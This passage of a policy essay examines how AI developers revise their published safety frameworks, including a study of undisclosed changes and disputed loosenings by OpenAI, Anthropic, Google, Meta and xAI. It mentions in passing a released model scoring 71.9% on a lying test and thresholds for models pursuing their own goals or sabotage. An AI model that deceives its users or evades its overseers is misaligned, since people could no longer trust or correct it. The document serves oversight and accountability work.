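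The developer also usually decides whether it has met its own standard. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assigns a model to the critical level "if we assess" that it would uniquely enable one of the company's threat scenarios. Even if a company applied that rule conscientiously, outsiders could have no way to show that a particular assessment was wrong. Trials also depend on researchers' judgement, but other teams can repeat them.

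Almost all the evidence for preregistration comes from comparing groups of studies, and it shows little about whether any single team was honest. A decision to withhold a model can't be rerun, and a developer may restrict only a handful of models in several years. If a developer is short of chips half the time and restricts three models purely for safety, at unrelated times, there is a one in eight chance that all three restrictions will coincide with a shortage. That would look damning but would be very weak evidence that the shortages motivated the restrictions. Pooling restrictions from many companies would give a larger sample, but would reveal more about the industry than about the company whose motives are in question.

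Finally, unforeseen dangers are harder for a developer to handle than for a researcher. Two of the 25 registered heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied found no effect on the primary outcome but a significant increase in total mortality. A sensible doctor would take those deaths seriously even though mortality was not the primary outcome. Researchers can label an unexpected finding as exploratory and test it in another study, but a company that discovers an unexpected danger in a finished model may have to restrict it at once.

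The company can still say plainly that no published trigger covered the case, and then write one before it tests its next model. If it cites the same danger a year later without having written the trigger, it can no longer claim to have been surprised.

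## How much of the change in safety frameworks companies disclose

Forbes and colleagues could compare the first and latest plans for each sleep trial because the registry keeps both. AI companies host their own safety frameworks and decide what to tell readers about each revision. This matters for judging motive, because publishing a threshold constrains a company only if people notice when it abandons the threshold. Otherwise, the company can loosen the threshold before a model reaches it and still comply with its framework.

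*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the first systematic measurement of this problem. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. That account may be a list of changes, a blog post or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every change of wording between two versions).

### How the study worked

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, the same twelve companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as having published one. Seven of them had released at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 of these pairs, counting a commitment once for each pair in which it appeared. Five of the other seven pairs came with a redline that already showed readers every edit.

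Zhu counted any statement of what the company will, intends to or may do as a commitment. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted new commitments as additions. If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu classed the commitment as weakened.

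A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firmly the company is obliged to act, what it discloses, or what it must do after a given result. This definition includes replacing "will" with "may" but excludes renumbering a paragraph.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of each material change. Meta used to rule out releasing a model at its "high" risk level and now allows release with proven safeguards. Meta disclosed this in its change log, so Zhu classed the change as announced. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but it wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu classed this change as partly announced, because readers could not tell whether reviews had become more or less frequent.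 OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, and later kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Zhu classed this change as silent, because OpenAI did not mention it in any of the twelve items in its change log.

The study reports two rates, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
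- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 31%. The strict rate also counts the partly announced changes and is 67%.

GovAI called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet, and critics still dispute Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic announced that decision and explained it at length, but it was less open about smaller changes. It stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, without saying so. It also described its new schedule for risk reports without mentioning that it had removed version 2.2's trigger for a full assessment, a fourfold gain in effective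 computing power. Its account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long, by far the longest in the study, but contained only three separate items.

### What companies left out

The table shows the eight traced revisions for which the company published an account. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
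|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
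| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

For about a third of the changes, companies mentioned the area but didn't say what had changed. This was especially common with triggers and thresholds. Of the 60 material changes to these, 60% count as undisclosed on the strict reading, which treats such a mention as silence, but only 18% do on the lenient one.

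The four revisions missing from the table are all by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of any of them. The overall rates therefore exclude the 88 material changes in those revisions. Counting all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Companies mostly loosened the commitments they already had. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu found across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. A separate review by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026 also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

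However, the 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these also count as material changes, loosenings make up slightly less than half of the total. It is debatable how much weight the additions deserve, since 57 of them come from a single Meta revision and a promise that a company "may" do something counts as much as one that it "will". But a reader who saw only the 75% figure might wrongly conclude that the frameworks had shrunk.

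Companies were also less open about loosening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, they did not disclose 70% of loosenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Someone who relied on the companies' accounts would learn of 57 loosenings and 26 strengthenings, a ratio of about two to one. The actual ratio in those eight revisions was about three and a half to one.

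On the lenient reading, this gap almost disappears. Companies did not mention 33% of loosenings and 30% of strengthenings. When they did mention a change, they were more often vague about loosenings than about strengthenings.

Companies that listed their changes had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for those that described them in prose, but with only eight revisions, that difference could easily be chance. A redline works better. Zhu also traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline showed all five material changes, whereas readers of the two written summaries alone would have missed or misunderstood two. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they loosen or tighten the policy.

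Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions to its safety framework, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

### How Google's "2x" disappeared

One of Google's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, a model reached this threshold if people could use it, or had used it, to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published that September, Google changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

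The new wording removes the example of a doubling and the baseline years. It also covers only a model that somebody "has" used to speed up progress, while the old wording included one that could be used that way. If AI had pushed progress to 2.2 times its 2020–2024 rate, outsiders could have made a strong case that Google had crossed the old threshold, but not the new one.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the revision for Google in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels to identify the threats that most needed strict governance, but they did not mention that the figure and the baseline had been removed. Because the announcement mentioned the definitions, Zhu classed the change as partly announced, so it counts as silent only on the strict reading.

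The change was material even if "2x" was only an example, as Google could argue. Zhu's own rules treat a change to an example as immaterial if the rule stays the same, but here the rule changed too, because the baseline years and the word "can" were part of it.

Google was similarly unclear about the rest of that revision. On the strict reading, it left all 17 loosenings undisclosed, compared with four of the seven strengthenings. In the same version, Google replaced three named councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function", which now decides on releases.

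Version 3.0 of Google's framework gives the dates of earlier versions but does not describe what changed. Readers have to compare it with version 2.0 to discover that Google once gave a number for the threshold. Someone who reads only the current text would see a vague threshold and might assume that nobody had found a way to make it more precise.

### Files that changed under the same label

Comparing numbered versions misses some edits, because companies sometimes replace a file without renaming it. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial. Google, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname.

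The only two material differences were in a Meta file that the company replaced in March 2025 while still calling it version 1.1. Meta's framework had covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equal the most advanced. In the condition for withholding a model, Meta also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario". Two people who downloaded version 1.1 a few weeks apart could therefore have had copies that covered different models.

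Zhu also found that outsiders cannot check the change log of Anthropic's separate compliance framework. The log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. To prevent similar disputes over other documents, Zhu published a cryptographic hash of every file in the collection.

### How far to trust the figures

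Zhu held the hypothesis being tested, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. Three fresh runs of the model produced codes that differed from the existing ones on 249 entries. Zhu examined those entries again, had new copies of the model code them without access to the earlier codes, and settled the remaining differences.

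Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether the company had announced it. On the 33 changes that required a choice between announced, partly announced and silent, the two models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

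Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. Even so, the models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate was less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because Zhu recoded many vague remarks from no announcement to partial announcement. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most material changes are not clearly disclosed is therefore fairly solid, but the share that companies don't mention at all depends heavily on how generously the coder reads vague remarks.

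All the coding models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The results show no sign that the models favoured it, since Anthropic's strict rates of 56% and 67% are unremarkable. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people would be.

The rates also depend on whether commitments or sections are counted. A company that loosens one section containing ten commitments and describes the change vaguely adds ten silent changes to the strict total. When Zhu counted sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

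The finding that companies are less open about loosenings is the least secure of the main results. It depends on the category that coders found hardest to apply, and the test that makes it look statistically significant treats every change as independent, although one person may have written the whole account. Comparing whole revisions avoids that problem, and the pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would show the pattern about 3.5% of the time. But in one of the seven, the gap was only two percentage points and rested on four strengthenings.

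The study also doesn't show whether 64% is high, because it has no comparison group. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary attempt to classify how internet platforms disclose policy changes, may eventually help supply one. The closest parallel from science is the audit of sleep trials, in which researchers seldom acknowledged altering a registry entry. The comparison is crude, but it gives little reason to think that AI companies are unusually secretive.

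Zhu does not infer intent. People who write a change log may record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed as a result. This would explain why the accounts are incomplete, but not why they would be vaguer about loosened commitments. Zhu thinks this vagueness better fits organisations that advertise their formal rules and say less about relaxing them, though staff may simply be keener to describe what they have added. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that the published text may not reflect a company's internal practice, since the company might improve its procedures while simplifying its public document. An undisclosed revision is therefore weak evidence of an opportunistic motive, as is an undisclosed departure from a research plan.

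### Checking conduct as well as wording

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a website, Watchtower, that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It does not calculate the share of edits that companies disclose. It also tracks whether companies follow their policies, which cannot be determined by comparing texts.

Gallagher describes several of the project's cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to do a new risk assessment after "a material increase in performance". It first told the project that its assessment of the earlier model applied to the update, then said it had done additional safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1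 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the update had been running on a new model.

OpenAI said in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy from May 2026, that it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's complaint that the company had released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law, that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. Zhu's method would not have detected this problem, because OpenAI is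 accused of ignoring the Frontier Governance Framework, not of changing its text.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight and looks for failures, so its cases cannot show how often companies keep their promises. They are most useful alongside a record of the frameworks' wording. For example, in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Zhu's comparison shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. Anyone who checks an xAI model against the current framework alone will find neither the limit nor any notice from xAI that it once existed.

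## Thresholds loosened close to a release or under competition

Zhu's totals count a change made in a quiet month the same as one made a week before a launch, but anyone judging motive should weigh them differently. A company that rewrites a threshold once it knows whether the rule will help or hurt it loses the advantage of precommitment. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic revised its own in May 2025 and February 2026, each time near the release of a new model or under strong competition.

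### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a clause about rivals

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI called for "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". The framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored above "medium" on any of them after safeguards. The highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

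In version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracked only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research and removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

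OpenAI released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report from the same month that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. But OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "medium" for persuasion, so the category had not yet stopped a release. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have stopped o3, because OpenAI no longer had to publish a rating.

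There is a reasonable case for the change. Fortune (2025) points out that the ability to persuade is not necessarily dangerous, and cites research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. It would also be difficult to write a threshold that covers manipulation but not good teaching. Still, OpenAI dropped a rule that could block a release and replaced it with policies that take effect mainly once a model is in use.

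OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

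Critics singled out this clause, according to Fortune. Its most useful part is the promise of public acknowledgement, since a company that keeps that promise cannot loosen a requirement secretly. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own view of how dangerous a rival's system is and how good its safeguards are, at a time when OpenAI has a commercial reason to match the rival.

The exception for competition may have weakened OpenAI's framework less than it seemed to. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses, and concluded that it guaranteed no practice for reducing risk. If they are right, OpenAI could have skipped mitigations under the framework even without the exception.

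OpenAI announced both changes, although Zhu found others in the same revision that it did not mention. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had already warned readers that the company's own list of changes was incomplete. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger who publishes as thezvi.)

### Anthropic narrows ASL-3 before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Anthropic had explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats the standard covers, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", or roughly, skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2 of its policy, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic applied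 the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution.

A skilled engineer with authorised access might copy the weights and sell them to a competitor without any government's help. The old footnote did not exclude this kind of thief, so a reader could expect ASL-3 to protect against such a theft. Under the new footnote, ASL-3 did not have to provide that protection.

Anthropic called the revision minor, referred readers to a changelog for details and published a redline. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later said that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

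A company that finds an impossible requirement in its own rules should say so and fix it. But Anthropic did this when the requirement was about to apply, and it changed the text instead of delaying the model. A company that only wanted to avoid the requirement would have done the same. Anthropic could have made the change easier to judge by stating how Opus 4's security would have fallen short of the old footnote.

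The other dispute was over a promise Anthropic made in September 2023, when it defined two safety levels and said it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to ensure that the company knew what the next level involved before it built models that might need it. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete reported that the company had reached ASL-3 without publishing a full definition of ASL-4.

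An Anthropic spokesperson first called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to the next level, and that the current policy did not contain them.

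By then Anthropic had a weaker promise in place of the original. Version 2.1, from March 2025, committed the company to re-evaluating its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. A redline on its website discussed the end of the original promise, but the summary of changes on the same site did not flag it. Obsolete added the redline to its article only after publication, so a reader of the summary could easily have missed the change.

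The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes a hasty change less likely, but outsiders still learn little about whether the reason for a change was good, because they do not see the deliberations.

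### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. In a later version, which GovAI quotes, the company called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

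Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It kept some promises that do not depend on its competitors, such as maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It moved tougher measures, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now calls its own safety goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any existing protection.

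On 10 February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which described a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy contained neither the threshold nor the requirement.

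Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. On 10 February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, and it had promised similar reports for more capable ones. It therefore did not drop the threshold to avoid all scrutiny. But its main announcement of version 3.0 omitted the threshold's removal, so people who read only that announcement would not have known to ask about it.

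Anthropic also had an unusually capable model when it published version 3.0, though the public could not have known this. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports Amodei as saying that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February. The timing does not show that the models prompted the revision, since Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, as saying that staff had discussed something similar since January 2025.

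Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later requirements were also more than any company could meet alone. RAND, a research institute, describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

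Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Rejecting this option counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted to avoid a burdensome rule could have chosen the easy definitions and attracted much less criticism.

### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's verdict

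Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it by arguing that companies that write rules years in advance will often choose badly, and that rigid rules then force them to spend effort on the wrong things. He thought the policy had worked best where it set a difficult but achievable goal, as ASL-3 had done for filters against weapons-related requests. He also argued that a careful company would achieve little by pausing alone, because less careful ones would take advantage of the pause rather than treat it as a warning.

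If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy could have forced it to stop. Karnofsky said he had felt enormous pressure to conclude from the tests that models fell short, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI describes the same perverse incentive.

A strict trigger, with a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold, gives the developer a reason to act but also a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Using an outside tester would largely solve this problem, but Anthropic instead reduced the penalty and continued to judge its own models.

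GovAI reacted badly to the change at first but then became more positive. It thinks Anthropic had three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose the influence to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used an exception, but would then have been tempted to understate the extra risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and add other measures, which GovAI preferred.

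GovAI still expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, while a report in which it admits high risk but justifies the release would attract less attention. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without publishing the new reports.

Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. For access restrictions, the loss of a clear trigger may be the most serious one, since outsiders can hardly check a company's conduct against a gradual judgement as they could against a trigger.

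### Clauses tied to what rivals do

Critics of version 3.0 often overlooked that Anthropic's promise had always contained an exception. The table shows how such clauses have changed.

| Version | When the clause applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", for example a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions |
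| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on the conditions described above |
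| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Other companies adopt stronger safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards than its basic ones |

In two and a half years, Anthropic went from a strict rule with an exception for emergencies to a modest rule that becomes stricter if others cooperate. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline, since Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and need a reason to lower them, and now needs a reason to raise them.

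The argument for such clauses is that one company stopping by itself may not make anyone safer. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one achieves less. But the exception can apply so often that the threshold has little effect, because a leading AI company nearly always has a competitor it considers less careful. If several companies have such a clause, each can cite the least cautious of them to justify using it.

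Outsiders can check OpenAI's condition more easily than Anthropic's, because they can see when a rival releases a model but not whether one is about to cross a threshold in private. They may still disagree about how dangerous a released model is. The condition about a clear lead is also hard for outsiders to check. When version 3.0 took effect, only people at Anthropic and those it had confided in knew about the Mythos models, which Amodei later said had given the company a lead of several months.

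Version 3.0 also contains a clause under which competition could strengthen Anthropic's protections. If a competitor has more effective protections and Anthropic could match them at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. GovAI welcomed this as an incentive to improve, but the clause does not address a danger that every company neglects.

### Was a revisable policy ever a commitment?

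Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that version 3.0 was a U-turn. Many people who had followed the company closely felt it had broken a promise, and Mowshowitz collected their evidence.

After Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a critic complained that it did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. According to Habryka, they also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

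Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's thresholds, not promising that they would never change. This reading is possible, but such a description would have been a strange way to reassure a critic who wanted to know whether the company would really stop. Thomas conceded that Anthropic and many of its employees had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part.

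Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, objected that people need to rely on commitments precisely when circumstances are unfavourable. He also said Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that such rules worked so that lawmakers would adopt them.

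The two sides often argue about different promises: to follow the policy while it is in force, and not to weaken it when following it becomes burdensome. Anthropic made the first promise in writing, and Thomas maintains that the company abides by what it publishes. The text did not include the second promise, but some of Anthropic's staff clearly gave people the impression that the company had made it, and the company benefited.

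A company's promise to follow a rule is worth little without some commitment not to change it, since a company that can change a rule overnight never has to break it. But Anthropic could not replace its whole policy overnight. More than a year passed between the first discussions of a new policy and its publication. Meanwhile, the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3, and it says the existing policy pushed it to develop better filters for that release. A rule that can be revised can therefore still bind a company for as long as revising it is slow or embarrassing.

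The old policy committed the company for months, but only weakly for years. The credibility of a particular restriction depends on how quickly the company could have changed the rule that required it. The footnote about insiders shows that even Anthropic could change some parts of its policy just before a release.

Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company responsible for making the promise. This seems the fairest position. If breaking a promise for a good reason had no consequences, companies would have little reason to think carefully before making one, and the public would have no reason to believe it.

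### When and how the company made the change

A threshold is in view when the company has reason to expect one of its next models to reach it. The table sorts the disputed changes by which thresholds were in view and by what the company told readers.

| Change | What was in view | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion | New models a day away, though no earlier model had reached the level that blocked release | Announced with a reason |
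| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4 | Opus 4 between two and seven months away | In a redline, but not flagged in the website's summary |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | Opus 4 eight days away | Announced, with a redline |
| Anthropic drops its threshold for entry-level research | A model that the company found hard to clear | Not mentioned in the main announcement |
| Anthropic ends its promise to pause | Higher thresholds that it had not crossed but thought it might within two years | Announced and explained at length |

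Anthropic was open about the insider exclusion but made it very late. Its earlier decision to drop the promise to define ASL-4 was less visible. Disclosure does not make up for bad timing, because when a company openly relaxes a rule in the week before it would apply, outsiders still have to guess whether the company would have made the change without that deadline.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the end of its promise to pause, which he considered more honest than silently breaking the promise later. Anthropic has also made later changes easier to find. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the new wording of two thresholds. The company also archives the earlier wording of safety goals that it completes or substantially alters.

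A late revision can also make a company stricter. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it did not specify what it would do about a model at its Critical level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. When it began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, with Astra close to that level, it also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs. Constantin reports that this monitoring added about 20% to the runs' computing costs.

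OpenAI judged Astra under its existing framework without waiting for the new one. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Applying the old threshold first is a good precedent because outsiders could see the result before OpenAI changed the rule.

### What a loosened rule does to later restrictions

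A company that has loosened a rule when it became costly will find it harder to convince people the next time it cites a rule. Suppose half of developers are principled and half are opportunists. When a rule is about to cost them money, principled developers loosen it 30% of the time, because some rules are mistaken, while opportunists loosen it 70% of the time.

An outsider who sees a developer loosen a published threshold should lower their estimate that the developer is principled from 50% to 30%. If the developer later keeps to another costly threshold and restricts a model, the estimate should return to 50%. For a developer that had never loosened a threshold, the same restriction would raise the estimate from 50% to 70%.

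Openness helps if principled developers are more likely than opportunists to announce that they have loosened a threshold. The next table assumes that principled developers announce it 80% of the time and opportunists 50% of the time.

| What the developer did earlier | Chance that it is principled | After a later, costly restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that outsiders know of | 50% | 70% |
| Loosened a rule and announced it | 41% | 62% |
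| Loosened a rule silently | 15% | 29% |

These numbers are invented, and the penalty for silence is probably too harsh, since companies fail to mention many changes out of carelessness. The figures in the last column apply only if the restriction costs the developer money, since readers can't infer the developer's motive from a profitable one.

The dispute over Anthropic's record has followed this pattern. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records the reply from Amodei, who defended the revision as necessary flexibility and listed nine decisions that had cost the company money. One was delaying the general release of the Mythos models until June, when better safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Constantin quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay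 had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Anthropic could have answered some of those suggestions by pointing to a published rule, but version 3.0 of its policy had none for Mythos. GovAI notes that Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explaining why. Those references had never been a formal threshold, but in the earlier policy Anthropic had at least said that it was assessing the capability.

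In the spring, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. On 30 November, Eadicicco reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The pause applies to releases, not development, and Anthropic's commitment that might once have required it no longer exists. Whether the pause meets Mowshowitz's test depends on how long it lasts and how much business Anthropic loses.

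## Rules and laws that limit changes to a threshold

A threshold hardly binds a company that can change it overnight, but banning all changes would lock in the company's mistakes. Central banks faced a similar choice when they published thresholds for raising interest rates. They also publish forecasts and votes, so outsiders can compare their promises with their actions.

### Two central banks and their unemployment thresholds

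After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut interest rates almost to zero. They also wanted people to believe that rates would stay low, since households and firms borrow and spend more when they expect cheap credit. But a promise to keep rates low is time-inconsistent, because a central bank may prefer to raise them once the economy recovers. Each bank therefore tied its promise to the unemployment rate.

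| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | December 2012, with unemployment at 7.7% | August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8% |
| Promise | To keep rates near zero at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5% | Not to raise rates at least until unemployment fell to 7% |
| Escape clauses | Forecast inflation above 2.5%, or public expectations of inflation drifting | The same two in slightly different terms, and a serious threat to financial stability |
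| When the bank expected to reach the threshold | Around mid-2015 | Around 2016 |
| First published figure below the threshold | 6.3%, for April 2014 | 6.9%, for the three months to February 2014 |
| First rise in rates | December 2015, with unemployment at 5.0% | November 2017, with unemployment at 4.3% |

Reaching the number ended each bank's promise not to raise rates but did not oblige it to raise them, as both banks explained at the time.

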